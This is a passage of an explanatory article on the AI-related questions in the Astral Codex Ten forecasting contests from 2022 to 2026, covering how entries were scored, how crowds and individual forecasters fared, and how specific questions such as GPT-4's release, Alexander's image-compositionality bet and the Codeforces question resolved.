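# AI questions in the Astral Codex Ten prediction contests

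## How the contests work and how forecasts are scored

The Astral Codex Ten (ACX) prediction contest is a yearly forecasting competition for readers of Scott Alexander's blog of the same name. At the start of the year, entrants assign probabilities to several dozen questions about the months ahead, on subjects including elections, wars, the price of Bitcoin and artificial intelligence. After the year ends, the organisers score those probabilities against what happened. Because hundreds or thousands of people answer the same questions by the same date, the contests provide a dated record of what an interested crowd expected of AI in each year since 2022.

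Alexander made and graded yearly predictions for years before the contests began; the list of past rounds in the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2022) starts with 2014. He graded them for calibration, meaning that about 70% of the things a person rates at 70% should happen. Sam Marks, a mathematics graduate student at Harvard, wanted a measure that could also tell a good forecaster from an uninformative one. In the rules for the first contest, Marks pointed out that someone who picks a random team in every basketball game and gives it a 50% chance of winning will finish the season almost perfectly calibrated, even though the predictions are uninformative. A scoring rule and a shared list of events solve that problem. Marks and Eric Neyman, who studied ways of combining forecasts at Columbia University, opened the 2022 contest to all readers.

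The 2022 contest took its questions from Astral Codex Ten's *Predictions For 2022*, where Alexander listed personal forecasts alongside revised versions of forecasts by Vox's Future Perfect section and the journalist Matt Yglesias. Entrants could see all these forecasts, and a blank answer defaulted to Alexander's. For 2023 Alexander drew up a separate set of 50 questions as a common standard for comparing forecasters and forecasting sites. Alexander announced in Astral Codex Ten's *2023 Prediction Contest* that Metaculus, a website that pools its users' probabilities, and Manifold, a play-money prediction market, had agreed to use it. Metaculus has run the contest since 2024, and in Astral Codex Ten's *Suggest Questions For Metaculus/ACX Forecasting Contest*, the call for 2026 questions, Alexander described the partnership as Metaculus "doing all the work and giving me credit".

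| Year | Organiser | Questions | Entrants | Deadline | Prizes | Who chose the questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Marks and Neyman, with Alexander as host | 74 on the form, 71 scored | 508 | 14 February | A mention on the blog and a free subscription | Alexander, partly from Vox and Yglesias |
| 2023 | Alexander | 50 | 3,295 in Blind Mode, 460 in Full Mode | 10 January (Blind), 1 February (Full) | At least four of $500 | Alexander, with help from Metaculus, Manifold and others |
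| 2024 | Metaculus | 42 | About 1,300 to 1,400, or 2,087 | 21 January | $2,500 | Probably Metaculus for the most part |
| 2025 | Metaculus, with Alexander | 33 (36 items on the site) | 2,975, or about 4,500 | 31 January | $10,000 | Alexander and Metaculus |
| 2026 | Metaculus | – | – | 17 January | $10,000 | ACX readers |

The 2024 entry in the last column is inferred from Astral Codex Ten's *Who Predicted 2023?* (2024), where Alexander hoped to be "more involved" in the 2025 version, which suggests a small role in 2024. For 2025, Alexander and Metaculus looked for questions that a judge could settle fairly and that everyone could have a view on. Alexander promised readers in Astral Codex Ten's *Try The 2025 ACX/Metaculus Forecasting Contest* that this ruled out more questions about obscure AI benchmarks. Readers suggested every question for 2026, and ten readers shared $3,000 for the best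 questions, according to Astral Codex Ten's *ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest 2026*.

Alexander gives two counts of 2025 entrants. He mentions more than 4,500 forecasters in the call for 2026 questions, but in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 419* he congratulates the winner on coming first out of 2,975. The larger figure seems to cover everyone who forecast on the site at any point in the year, and the smaller one those with a forecast standing at the deadline. Metaculus keeps a site leaderboard separate from the contest ranking, and in Entropic Thoughts' *ACX 2025 Prediction Contest Retrospective* one entrant reported placing 218th out of 4,557. The same entrant came 138th out of 2,087 in 2024, though a commenter on Astral Codex Ten put that year's participation at only 1,300 to 1,400. Metaculus also admitted forecasting bots in 2025, and the best of them finished ninth.

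### Blind Mode, Full Mode and the snapshot

The 2022 rules barred entrants from looking at prediction markets and limited research to five minutes per question. In 2023 Alexander split the contest in two. Blind Mode kept those restrictions and also barred entrants from looking at anyone else's answers. Full Mode allowed any source and any amount of work. Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *stage 2 of prediction contest* that there was "no such thing as cheating, short of time travel or murdering competitors". When Blind Mode closed on 10 January, he published the anonymised answers so that Full Mode entrants could average them or use more sophisticated methods on them.

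A Full Mode entry is therefore not an independent opinion. Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, for example, compared Manifold's prices with the blind answers of superforecasters (people with a strong record in earlier tournaments). He then adjusted the result where it looked wrong, and outscored all but four of the entrants in both modes. Blind Mode is the better guide to what ordinary readers believed in early January, while Full Mode better shows what people could predict three weeks later by doing research and pooling forecasts.

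Metaculus replaced the two modes with a single snapshot of each user's forecasts. Under the rules in Metaculus' *ACX 2024 Prediction Contest* (2024), users could revise their forecasts as often as they liked, but only the probabilities standing at 11:59 pm Pacific time on 21 January counted for the contest. Later changes still counted toward the crowd's forecast and the site's own leaderboards. The 2025 and 2026 contests work the same way, with different dates.

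To stop entrants from copying the crowd, Metaculus hid the community prediction, its pooled median of users' forecasts, until 1 February 2024, eleven days after the snapshot. In 2023 it hid the prediction until Blind Mode closed. Copying would have worked very well, since the plain average of all 508 entries in 2022 would have placed at the 84th percentile. In 2023 the average reached the 95th percentile and Metaculus's own forecast the 99.5th.

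When one crowd's forecasts are hidden, contestants can still consult others. The blogger and former trader Zvi Mowshowitz wrote down a guess for each 2024 question before looking at its Manifold price, then entered a compromise between the two on Metaculus. In *2024 ACX Predictions*, he also expected Manifold's prices for unlikely events to be somewhat too high, because correcting them ties up play money for a year for very little return. Some forecasts in a January snapshot are therefore already partly based on market prices, which have their own biases.

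With a long entry period, an event may also happen while the contest is still open. Someone who entered 30% on the first day would then lose to someone who waited and entered 99%. The 2023 rules therefore removed any question whose event occurred before the relevant deadline, which was 10 January for Blind Mode and 1 February for Full Mode. For a similar reason, Metaculus withdrew a question in 2024 about a crewed flight of Artemis II toward the Moon after NASA said there would be no such flight that year.

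Because of the removal rule, the contests can understate quick successes when used to measure the pace of AI. A question about a model's release would have been removed if the model came out in the first week of January 2023, whereas a question heading for No usually stays open until December. The distortion is probably slight because the removal window is only a few weeks.

### Scoring

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, with 1 for Yes and 0 for No, so lower is better. The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, and higher is better. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* defines the peer score as the average difference between one forecaster's log score and everyone else's on the same question, multiplied by 100.

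Suppose a forecaster says 80% and a single rival says 60%. If the event happens, their Brier scores are (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 and (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16. The forecaster's peer score is 100 × (ln 0.8 − ln 0.6), or about +29, and the rival gets −29, since peer scores on a question sum to zero. If the event does not happen, the Brier scores are 0.64 and 0.36. They gave No probabilities of 20% and 40%, so the forecaster's peer score is 100 × (ln 0.2 − ln 0.4), or about −69.

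The bolder forecast loses more when it fails than it gains when it succeeds. It improves the score on average only if the true chance of the event is above roughly 71% under the peer score, or 70% under Brier. The two rules give nearly the same result for a moderate disagreement like this one, but they diverge at extreme probabilities. A forecaster who says 99% and is wrong has a Brier score of 0.98, close to the worst possible value of 1. The log score for the same mistake is −4.6, and at 99.9% it is −6.9. Because the log score has no lower limit in theory, a few overconfident answers can ruin an entry's overall score.

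Both rules are proper, which means that forecasters get the best average score by reporting their honest beliefs. A contest with one winner instead rewards forecasts that maximise the chance of coming first. Ryan Kupyn, who won in 2022, explained on Astral Codex Ten (2023) that this had been the aim. Kupyn thought other people underrated the chance of a Russian invasion of Ukraine, and gave several related outcomes higher probabilities than they deserved in isolation, reasoning that last place was no worse than second. Metaculus acknowledged in its 2024 rules that its fixed prizes, with $1,000 for first place, departed from its usual practice of aligning payouts with proper scoring. By 2025 the prizes were much flatter, and the leading entrants received about $100 each. A winning entry, particularly from an early contest, is poor evidence of what the forecaster believed.

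In 2022 Marks and Neyman scored entrants by log loss, the log score with its sign reversed, summed over questions. An entrant who put 50% on everything would have scored 40.21, and a perfect forecaster would have scored 0. Kupyn scored 25.68, and 11% of entrants did worse than 40.21. In 2024 Metaculus summed peer scores at the snapshot, so a skipped question counted as zero, the same as an average performance. The 2025 and 2026 contests presumably follow the same rule, since Metaculus has ranked its tournaments by summed peer scores since March 2024 and commenters on the 2025 announcement described log scoring at a single date.

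Sources disagree about how the 2023 contest was scored. *ACX 2023 prediction contest* (jbreffle, 2024) states that the organisers used the Brier score, while Alexander wrote that Neyman had used "the Metaculus scoring function". Alexander's version is more credible. Before anyone had announced the scoring method, Jordan Breffle chose the Brier score for an app that explores the contest data. Breffle explained this in the comments on Astral Codex Ten and accepted that the contest had used the Metaculus function. An entrant had earlier quoted the rules on Astral Codex Ten as saying only that the contest would "probably" use a Brier score.

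It is less clear which Metaculus function Neyman used, because the site has several. Alexander gave the median participant a score of 0 "by definition" but also reported average scores that varied from question to question. Those varying averages do not fit peer scores, which would average zero on every question. An older Metaculus measure, the relative score, compares each forecast with the median and would fit both remarks, though Alexander never named it. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 320*, Alexander admitted that the criteria allowed two algorithms, which produced different sets of winners.

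Rankings changed in other years too. A participant found errors in how the organisers had resolved some 2022 questions, and seven people ended up sharing the top five places. Alexander delayed announcing the 2024 winners while some scores were recalculated, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 369* (2025). The probabilities people submitted are more reliable evidence than the leaderboards because these corrections did not change them.

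### Snapshot and closing forecasts

Metaculus and Manifold let users keep forecasting until a question closes, and their pages display the last figure most prominently. That figure is easy to mistake for a prediction made before the outcome was known. Metaculus' *In 2023 will OpenAI release GPT-4?* shows a community prediction of 99.9% and a resolution of Yes, but RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will OpenAI release a fifth generation of its generative pre-trained transformer model* (2023) notes that OpenAI released the model in March 2023, so forecasters already knew the outcome by the time the question closed.

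An early forecast can differ greatly from a market's last price. In mid-February 2023, Manifold traders gave a 23% chance that Bitcoin would end the year above $30,000, according to Zvi's review, *2023 prediction evaluations*. The last price in Accrue's *Markets by ACX Bot*, a list of the Manifold markets, is 98%. Bitcoin's rise was among the year's biggest surprises, but a reader who saw only the last price would conclude that traders had expected it. Late forecasts don't always approach the right answer, either. Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022) shows a final forecast of 90% on a question that resolved No.

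The snapshot forecast is the right one for judging foresight. Its date still matters, because the deadlines range from 10 January to 14 February, and someone who enters in mid-February has had an extra month of news.

### Four types of AI question

The AI questions fall into four types: model releases, where a developer must release a particular kind of product; capability milestones, where a system must pass a test or do a job; company events, such as a lawsuit or a change of leadership at an AI firm; and policy, which covers laws and government orders.

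The 2022 list had one AI question, a capability milestone from Vox about whether AI would discover a drug promising enough for clinical trials. The 2023 list had six. Two were about model releases, GPT-4 and a "DALL-E, but for videos" (DALL-E is OpenAI's image generator). The other four fit best under capability milestones: Alexander's bet about image models (with Edwin Chen as the judge), self-driving cars, an AI victory in a programming competition, and a deepfake that caused real damage. The deepfake question fits awkwardly because it depended more on harm and press coverage than on what the technology could do. Neither year had an AI question about company events or policy.

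AI has been an advertised subject of every contest since Metaculus took over, but the contest pages give only the total number of questions, not the number on each subject. The 2026 set has at least one policy question, quoted by a commenter on Astral Codex Ten, on whether the United States will enact a federal AI safety statute or executive order. A 2025 question about whether a rationalist, effective altruist or AI safety researcher would appear on Joe Rogan's podcast belongs to none of the four types, since it depended on Rogan's choice of guests. Only model releases and capability milestones bear directly on how fast AI is advancing, since a new law or a lawsuit can result from an election or a quarrel as easily as from rapid progress.

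## The 2022 and 2023 contests: individual entries on AI

The 2022 contest had only one AI question, which came from Vox and was about drug discovery. Some of the answers to it are only Alexander's default. Vox's writers were not much of a guide for entrants who copied them, since by Alexander's quick calculation on Astral Codex Ten, Vox would have finished in the 17th percentile on the questions it shared with the contest.

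More information is available on the six AI questions of 2023. The published Blind Mode entries include survey answers from people who had agreed to share them. In *2023 prediction evaluations*, Zvi Mowshowitz recorded the crowd forecasts on the same questions, using prices from mid-February 2023, two weeks after the Full Mode deadline.

| AI question for 2023 | Manifold, mid-February | Metaculus, mid-February | Metaculus, last forecast | Outcome |
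|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI releases GPT-4 | 91% | – | 99.9% | Yes |
| A product like DALL-E, but for videos | 85% | Low 90s | – | Yes |
| An image model wins Alexander's bet | 71% | – | 90% | No |
| AI wins a programming competition | 42% | – | 1% | No |
| A damaging deepfake makes the front page | 39% | 35% | 75% | Yes |
| Self-driving cars in rush-hour traffic | 21% | – | – | No |

Mowshowitz's own bets slightly affected the Manifold figures. The 71% is the price of an order he traded against, and the others are the prices just after his trades. The average squared error of the six is about 0.19, compared with 0.25 for answering 50% every time. More than three-quarters of the total error comes from the image bet and the deepfake question, where the outcome depended heavily on how a judge read the criteria.

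### What counted as a Yes

Alexander's question about GPT-4 was "Will OpenAI release GPT-4?" *Register your predictions for 2023* (2022), a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, reproduces the definition that came with it. OpenAI had to present the model as released or complete, show examples of what it could do, and offer some outsiders access within a reasonable time. A model with another name would count if it was as clear a successor to GPT-3 as GPT-3 had been to GPT-2. The definition did not require a model named GPT-4 to reach any level of performance, so the forecast was mostly about OpenAI's schedule. Mowshowitz considered whether recent trouble with Microsoft's Bing chatbot might make the companies hold back, and dismissed the idea. He later thought the right probability in February had been above 95%.

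The video question was also easier than it sounds, because clips had to last at least ten seconds, with no requirement for quality. One entrant complained on Astral Codex Ten that Google's Imagen Video had already met the standard in 2022. Mowshowitz found every video generator of 2023 disappointing and "rather useless", but had no doubt that they met the standard.

"Will AI win a programming competition?" set a higher bar, requiring a major news source to report that an AI had taken the top prize against at least two good participants, defined as people likely to perform above the level of an average employee at a big technology company. An AI company could sponsor the event. In February, Mowshowitz put the chance at 50% or more, reasoning that the new money and publicity around AI gave companies good reason to stage such a contest. He later found no sign that anyone had done it, "despite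 AI being remarkably good at coding". The 1% on Metaculus' *In 2023 will AI win a programming competition?* is a late figure. The crowd's baseline score on the same page was 47.2, about what a constant forecast of 31% would have earned over the year, on a scale where a constant 50% earns 0 and certainty in the right answer earns 100. *Will an AI win a coding contest on Codeforces in 2024?* (RyanBeck, 2024) limited the idea to a single website and also resolved No.

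Alexander asked whether "a successful deepfake attempt causing real damage" would reach the front page of a major news source. The damage could be as slight as upsetting one nameable person, but it had to come from the victim believing the fake. One entrant noted that if someone forged a video of a man committing a crime and a jury convicted him, the case might not count, because the victim himself had not believed the video. Another thought a fake video of Volodymyr Zelensky telling Ukrainian soldiers to surrender had probably already met the criteria in 2022.

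The question resolved Yes on 5 March 2024, two months after 2023 ended. According to Metaculus' *In 2023 will a successful deepfake attempt causing real damage* (2022), the crowd's last forecast was 75%, with a range from 61% to 85%. By then forecasters had seen nearly all the year's news, so most of their remaining doubt was presumably about how the question would be resolved. Mowshowitz, who lost his bet, could not say afterwards which article had counted or who had suffered the harm.

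One entrant listed seven of the fifty questions as mostly a matter of guessing how the evaluator would rule. Four of them were about AI: the image bet, deepfakes, the programming competition and video.

### The image bet

In image generation, compositionality is the ability to combine the parts of a description correctly. One prompt in Alexander's bet was "a 3D render of an astronaut in space holding a fox wearing lipstick". A model can draw an astronaut, a fox and lipstick but still fail by putting the lipstick on the astronaut, as OpenAI's DALL-E 2 did in June 2022. One of its other errors was a figure that was half fox and half astronaut. Surge AI, Edwin Chen's data-labelling company, compared DALL-E to a bag-of-words model, which represents the words in a sentence but not how they relate to each other.

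Alexander expected a slightly better language model to fix most of these failures, perhaps within months. A reader called Vitor instead thought the failures came from the lack of an internal model of the world, and called the problem "AI-complete", meaning about as hard as building a general intelligence. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of current AI methods, had been making a similar case about compositionality. Alexander and Vitor bet $100 on their disagreement.

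Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* gives the terms. On 1 June 2025 the two would take the best image model either could access and generate ten images for each of five prompts. Besides the fox, the prompts described a woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder and a key in its mouth, a man in a factory looking at a cat in a top hat, a child riding a llama with a bell on its tail, and a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball. Each prompt also specified a style, such as stained glass or pixel art. Alexander would win if at least three prompts produced an image correct in every detail. The writer Gwern would settle any disagreement.

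These terms set a strict standard for detail but required only one correct image in ten for each prompt. A model that drew a given scene correctly only one time in five would have an 89% chance of meeting that requirement. DALL-E 2 still failed all five prompts.

In September 2022 Alexander declared victory in Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*. Google staff had run the prompts on Imagen, a model then closed to the public, and Alexander counted the cat, llama and basketball images as correct. Another Google model, Parti, got two right, and Stable Diffusion got none. Google had announced Imagen in May, so Alexander concluded that the technology had probably been good enough before the bet.

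Many readers objected. Imagen refused to draw people, so Alexander had substituted robots, and the robot farmer was identifiable mainly by a small hat. The bell on the llama's tail looked more like a globe, and the basketball was closer to orange than red. Marcus questioned how much anyone could conclude from five prompts, and Alexander conceded in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 242* that some of the criticism was sensible. Chen then surveyed people on whether the pictures matched, and most accepted one or two. Alexander withdrew the claim and added it to his public list of mistakes, in a notice quoted on the page *Edwin Chen* in an archive of the blog.

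Because of this dispute, Alexander worded the 2023 question unusually, asking whether an image model would "win Scott Alexander's bet on compositionality, to Edwin Chen's satisfaction" during the year. Mowshowitz bet on No in February because the question required Chen's satisfaction. He inferred from Chen's response to the first claim that Chen wanted a picture from which a person could work out the prompt, which is much harder to produce than a picture that matches the prompt.

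Chen (2024) published the verdict on 8 January in *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet*. DALL-E 3, the better of the two models, passed two of the five prompts, the cat and the farmer. The llama's tail still had no bell, the raven had no key in its mouth, and in the one picture where the fox wore lipstick, the astronaut was not quite holding it. The question resolved No because three passes were needed.

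The 90% on Metaculus almost certainly dates from the end of December 2023. Forecasting closed on 31 December, eight days before the ruling. Its users had seen DALL-E 3's pictures and expected Chen to accept them. Only 85 people forecast on this question, fewer than half as many as on the programming or deepfake questions. Manifold's traders were less confident, at 62%, while they waited for his ruling. Some of them were furious at the decision, but it was defensible. Mowshowitz had tried the prompts on DALL-E 3 himself, generating two images for each, and found one clear success and one borderline case.

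Image models passed the test soon afterwards. In December 2024 a reader tried the prompts on a newer Google model in *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3* and found the results fairly convincing, but worried that Chen might not think the basketball red enough. Alexander gave a set of Imagen 3 pictures from that month three out of five, enough to win, but could not reach Chen for a ruling. On 1 June 2025, the date set in the bet, ChatGPT's 4o model got all five prompts right on the first attempt, and Gwern agreed that Alexander had won. The model still failed a longer prompt that combined the fox, the basketball, the raven and a newspaper. The entrants who said Yes for 2023 were wrong by one prompt and, if Alexander's scoring of Imagen 3 is right, by no more than a year, while Vitor was further off in doubting that three years would be enough.

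### How the forecasting methods ranked

Alexander compared individuals with several ways of pooling forecasts across all fifty questions. The percentiles below, from Astral Codex Ten, show where each would have placed among the entrants.

| Forecaster or method | Percentile |
|---|---|
| Median superforecaster, of 56 | 70th |
| Top scorers of 2022 who entered again (five people, on average) | 88th |
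| Manifold | 89th |
| Average of all participants | 95th |
| Average of the superforecasters | Between 95th and 98th |
| Samotsvety, a forecasting team | 98th |
| Metaculus | 99.5th |
| Ezra Karger | Above 99.9th |

Averaging forecasts helped more than individual skill. The typical superforecaster beat 70% of entrants, while an average of superforecasters beat at least 95%. The top scorers of 2022 who returned did well but not brilliantly, and Alexander concluded that luck separates a very good forecaster from a winner. Someone who answered 50% to every question would have scored slightly better than the mean participant, which is less surprising given how heavily the scoring penalizes overconfidence.

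Manifold's result is odd because its markets averaged about 150 traders, yet Alexander noted that the median answer of 150 randomly chosen entrants would have done better. In 2022 prediction markets had reached the 99.5th percentile, although most of those prices came from Manifold markets with fewer than ten traders each. Two contests with such different results are not enough to show that either kind of crowd is better. The comparison also isn't entirely fair, because Metaculus users and Manifold traders could research for as long as they liked. Samotsvety's score reflects one member's forecasts, which Alexander received late and trusted were made in January.

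### Whether better forecasters did better on AI

Alexander also calculated the correlation between forecasters' scores on each question and their overall scores. A negative correlation means that weak forecasters beat strong ones on that question, which tends to happen when an unlikely event occurs. None of the outcomes he picked out as surprising was about AI. They were Bitcoin's rise, the fall in inflation, Joe Biden's low approval rating and the failure of SpaceX's Starship to reach orbit.

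Correlations of this kind are unreliable in the 2023 data. In Alexander's table, weak forecasters did better on three questions about Ukrainian cities changing hands. A reader on Astral Codex Ten repeated the analysis with Jordan Breffle's table of entries and got the opposite result, possibly because one table used Full Mode answers and the other used Blind Mode answers. An earlier version of Breffle's table also had a column sorted separately from the rest, which matched its answers to the wrong people.

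The same reader found a lot of noise in the entries. About a fifth of those who forecast all three cities gave at least one implausible combination, such as rating Ukraine more likely to take Sevastopol than Luhansk. The mean forecasts for the cities were 33%, 44% and 34%, and the medians were 30%, 40% and 25%. None of the cities changed hands, so the median was closer to the outcome each time. Careless answers probably also pull the Blind Mode averages on AI toward 50%, which makes the median a better summary of what entrants believed.

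Mowshowitz, who placed 54th of 508 in 2022, was on the right side of four of the six AI markets, losing on deepfakes and the programming competition. He won 30 of the 42 markets he evaluated, so he did about as well on AI as on everything else. Karger, the strongest forecaster with a known track record, wrote that his answer on the video question differed by more than 15 percentage points from the average of Manifold and a group of superforecasters. He had selected that group for good sense, keeping only people who gave stocks and Bitcoin between a 30% and an 80% chance of rising. Karger did not say whether his answer on video was higher or lower than the average, so it is unclear whether the difference helped or hurt him.

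Pooling forecasts also helped on the AI questions, but more on some than on others. The Metaculus crowd's peer score was 28.1 on deepfakes and 23.6 on the programming competition, meaning the pooled forecast gave the true outcome roughly 1.3 times the probability that individual users typically gave it. The score was only 2.1 on GPT-4 and 3.2 on the image bet. Most people were confident and right about GPT-4, while the crowd and its members seem to have made much the same mistake on the image bet.

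Metaculus did much better than Manifold overall, but not on the AI questions. In mid-February, its forecast was closer than Manifold's to the outcome on video, but further away on deepfakes and, before Mowshowitz's trade, on the programming competition. At the end of the year, it was also further away on the image bet. Four questions are far too few to rank the sites, and one more correct picture from DALL-E 3 would have made Metaculus's 90% the better forecast.

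## The 2024 to 2026 contests: Metaculus crowd forecasts on AI

After Metaculus took over in 2024, what entrants expected from AI was recorded mostly as crowd forecasts. The crowd's probability at the snapshot is the most useful figure but also the hardest to recover, because the question pages now display the last forecast. For 2024, the best substitutes are the Manifold prices that Zvi Mowshowitz wrote down alongside his own blind guesses in early January, about two weeks before the snapshot. Entropic Thoughts' *ACX 2024 Prediction Contest Halfway Review* (2024) gives another entrant's full set of forecasts, with reasons.

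### Four AI questions in 2024

| AI question for 2024 | Manifold, early January | Mowshowitz, blind | Entropic Thoughts | Metaculus, last forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An AI wins a coding contest on Codeforces | 16% | 10% | 24% | 0.8% | No |
| OpenAI publishes information describing Q* | 26% | 35% | 46% | 2% | No |
| Ilya Sutskever still leads OpenAI's Superalignment team at the end of the year | 60% | 60% | 50% | 1% | No |
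| A member of Congress introduces legislation limiting the use of LLMs | – | – | 55% | 56% | Yes |

Codeforces is a website that runs programming contests and rates its entrants. Mowshowitz noted that AI could already perform at about the 85th percentile, but he thought a win was more than a year away because the best programmers are so much better than average ones. He kept his forecast at 10% after seeing Manifold's price.

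The blogger at Entropic Thoughts, who admitted to having no idea how the contests work, reached 24% by splitting the year into three cases. The blogger gave AI a 70% chance of staying below the world's best programmers, with a 5% chance of a win in that case; a 10% chance of matching them, with a 20% chance of a win; and a 20% chance of surpassing them, with a 90% chance of a win. The weighted total is 23.5%, and more than three-quarters of it comes from the case where AI surpasses the best programmers within twelve months.

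AI fell far short of that. At the end of 2024, the highest AI rating on Codeforces was 2727, for OpenAI's o3, and the highest human rating was 3985, according to Manifold's *Will an AI model achieve superhuman ELO on Codeforces*. On this type of scale, a 400-point gap means odds of ten to one, so o3 would finish ahead of the top-rated human about once in 1,400 contests. Still, 2727 is an international grandmaster's rating on the site, far above the 85th percentile. AI programming improved enormously that year, but the question resolved No because only first place counted.

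In November 2023, press reports gave the name Q* to an unreleased OpenAI method. Mowshowitz reasoned that OpenAI publishes little, and that if Q* was important enough to discuss, the company had good reason to keep quiet about it. He still guessed 35%, because almost any description would count, and then accepted Manifold's lower figure. Entropic Thoughts guessed that companies acknowledge a leaked discovery about 70% of the time, because the publicity is valuable, and then adjusted down to 46%.

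OpenAI may well have released Q* without using that name. In July 2024 Reuters linked Q* to a project called Strawberry, and later that year OpenAI released o1, a model with the rumoured abilities. Commenters on Manifold's *Is OpenAI's Q\* real?* considered the connection fairly clear but thought OpenAI would probably never confirm it. The question resolved No, so it was a better test of whether OpenAI would confirm the method than of whether it had developed it.

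The crowd earned a baseline score of 63.3 on Metaculus' *Will OpenAI publish information describing Q\* (Q-Star) in 2024?* (2024), about what a constant forecast of 22% would have earned over the year. Its peer score was 51.7, nearly twice its peer score on the 2023 deepfake question. The contest's format may explain part of the crowd's lead over other forecasters. Entrants didn't need to return after the January snapshot, so many old forecasts presumably stayed in place while the crowd forecast, which gives recent forecasts more weight, moved toward No.

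Sutskever was OpenAI's chief scientist and had taken part in the board's brief removal of its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. The Superalignment team worked on how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Manifold's *Will Ilya Sutskever still lead OpenAI’s Superalignment team* required him to have a primary and active role in directing the team, under that name or another, when 2025 began. Mowshowitz guessed that Sutskever believed powerful AI was close, saw OpenAI as the place that mattered and wanted to stay. His blind forecast of 60% matched the market. The blogger at Entropic Thoughts instead asked how often people in uncomfortable jobs leave within a year, and forecast 50%.

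On 17 January, four days before the snapshot, Altman said in an Axios interview that he was not sure of Sutskever's exact status at the company. A commenter quoted the interview on the Manifold page. Entrants who had already forecast 60% could still revise their forecasts. Sutskever left on 14 May (Metz, 2024, *Key player in on-again, off-again ouster of OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*), and the last forecast on Metaculus' *Will Ilya Sutskever still lead OpenAI’s Superalignment team* was 1%.

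The fourth question concerned large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Mowshowitz accidentally left it out, counting 36 questions instead of 37, and a reader supplied it. Entropic Thoughts put it at 55%, "based on nothing in particular", though the blogger noted that many kinds of bill could count.

The crowd forecast was 56% when Metaculus' *Will a member of the United States Congress introduce legislation* (2024) resolved Yes on 19 March 2024. Hindsight seems to have had unusually little effect on this closing forecast. Had most users known of a bill that clearly qualified, the figure would have been in the nineties. The range from 38% to 65% on another copy of the Metaculus page suggests that they either had not noticed the bill or doubted that it would count. Forecasters had one direct precedent, the same question for 2023, which had resolved No according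 to Metaculus' *Will a member of the United States Congress introduce legislation* (2022).

On the three questions with a Manifold price, the average squared error was 0.15 for Manifold, 0.16 for Mowshowitz's blind guesses and 0.17 for Entropic Thoughts. Manifold and Mowshowitz lost most of their points on the question about Sutskever, whose departure had little to do with the state of the technology. For the contest as a whole, Entropic Thoughts estimated halfway through the year that the crowd's forecasts at the deadline would earn a Brier score of 0.167, compared with 0.176 for its own forecasts and 0.183 for Mowshowitz's blind guesses. These estimates, which assumed that the crowd's mid-year probabilities were correct, were probably too optimistic. The actual score for Entropic Thoughts was 0.21.

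### Starbucks and Joe Rogan in 2025

At least two of the 2025 questions involved AI, and neither required knowledge of benchmarks. One was whether, by the end of the year, people in the US would be able to order Starbucks for delivery through one of several leading AI products. A judge could in principle check this by placing an order, which made the vague expectation that chatbots would start doing errands testable.

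The crowd forecast on Metaculus' *Will US residents be able to order Starbucks delivery* (2025) was 75.1% when Metaculus annulled the question on 30 January, one day before the contest deadline. A second copy of the Metaculus page shows a range of 60% to 90% among 1,298 forecasters. This is one of the few surviving crowd forecasts that date from a contest's entry period.

The most likely reason for the annulment is that a new product made the question's wording ambiguous. On 23 January OpenAI released Operator, an agent that uses a web browser on a person's behalf. An agent that can use an ordinary website can arguably order from any shop that has one. If that counted, the answer was already Yes while people were still entering forecasts. Otherwise, the criteria needed a distinction that their writer had not foreseen. This explanation is an inference from the dates, but it fits the reaction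 of an Astral Codex Ten reader who called the question their favourite of 2025 and took its annulment as a lesson in how hard it is to write in every necessary exception. Some of the 75% may also reflect Operator's release, since users had a week to respond to it. Nobody received a score on the question, so the annulment also affects any count of how often entrants under-predicted AI.

The other question was whether any rationalist, effective altruist or AI safety researcher would appear on *The Joe Rogan Experience*, a popular podcast, before 2026. Rationalists here are members of the online community around blogs such as Alexander's, and effective altruists try to do the most good with their money and careers. In late March 2025, the crowd forecast on Metaculus' *Will any rationalist, effective altruist, or AI safety researcher* (2025) was 60%, with a range from 40% to 75%.

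The question evidently resolved Yes, because Entropic Thoughts lists it among four on which the blogger did much worse than the crowd. The blogger blamed overlooking two facts. Rogan interviews so many people that even a narrow description has a good chance of fitting one of them, and "AI safety researcher" was becoming a more common job title. The growth of that profession is at most an indirect sign of technical progress.

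A better-known question from the same year, whether a major AI lab would claim to have built artificial general intelligence (AGI), appears to belong to a different contest. RyanBeck (2024) opened it, as *Will a major AI lab claim in 2025 that they have developed*, on 20 December 2024 for Vox's Future Perfect contest, three weeks before the ACX questions went up. In November 2025, the crowd gave it a 1% chance. Vox's contest shared some questions with the ACX one, but the rest were much easier, and the crowd's Brier score there was around 0.07. Counting the AGI question here would credit ACX forecasters with an easy No and make them look better on AI.

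According to Entropic Thoughts, the crowd's Brier score was 0.17 on the 32 yes-or-no ACX questions of 2025 that resolved definitively. A forecaster who gave the correct outcome a 59% probability every time would score about the same. The blogger scored 0.21 and was closer to the truth than the crowd on 13 of the 32 questions. If the crowd's 60% on Rogan had also been its snapshot forecast, its squared error on that question would have been 0.16, close to its average for the year.

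### Songs, puzzles and laws in 2026

At least four of the 2026 questions concern AI, and all cover events up to 31 December 2026. The latest available forecasts come from different months, and only the one on AI law dates from close to the 17 January snapshot.

One question is whether an AI-created song will reach the top 20 of the Billboard Hot 100, the main American singles chart. In August 2026 the Metaculus crowd gave this a 26% chance (*Will an AI-created song chart in the top 20*). In favour, users cited AI songs that had reached the middle of the Hot 100 in 2025, a $3 million record deal for the AI artist Xania Monet, and a Spotify viral chart in Sweden on which half the songs were AI-generated. Against it, they cited YouTube's plan to withdraw its data from Billboard's charts and a November 2025 headline about Billboard blocking an AI song from the Hot 100. That headline is hard to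 reconcile with the claim that AI songs had already charted there, and it suggests that the outcome depends partly on which songs Billboard will admit.

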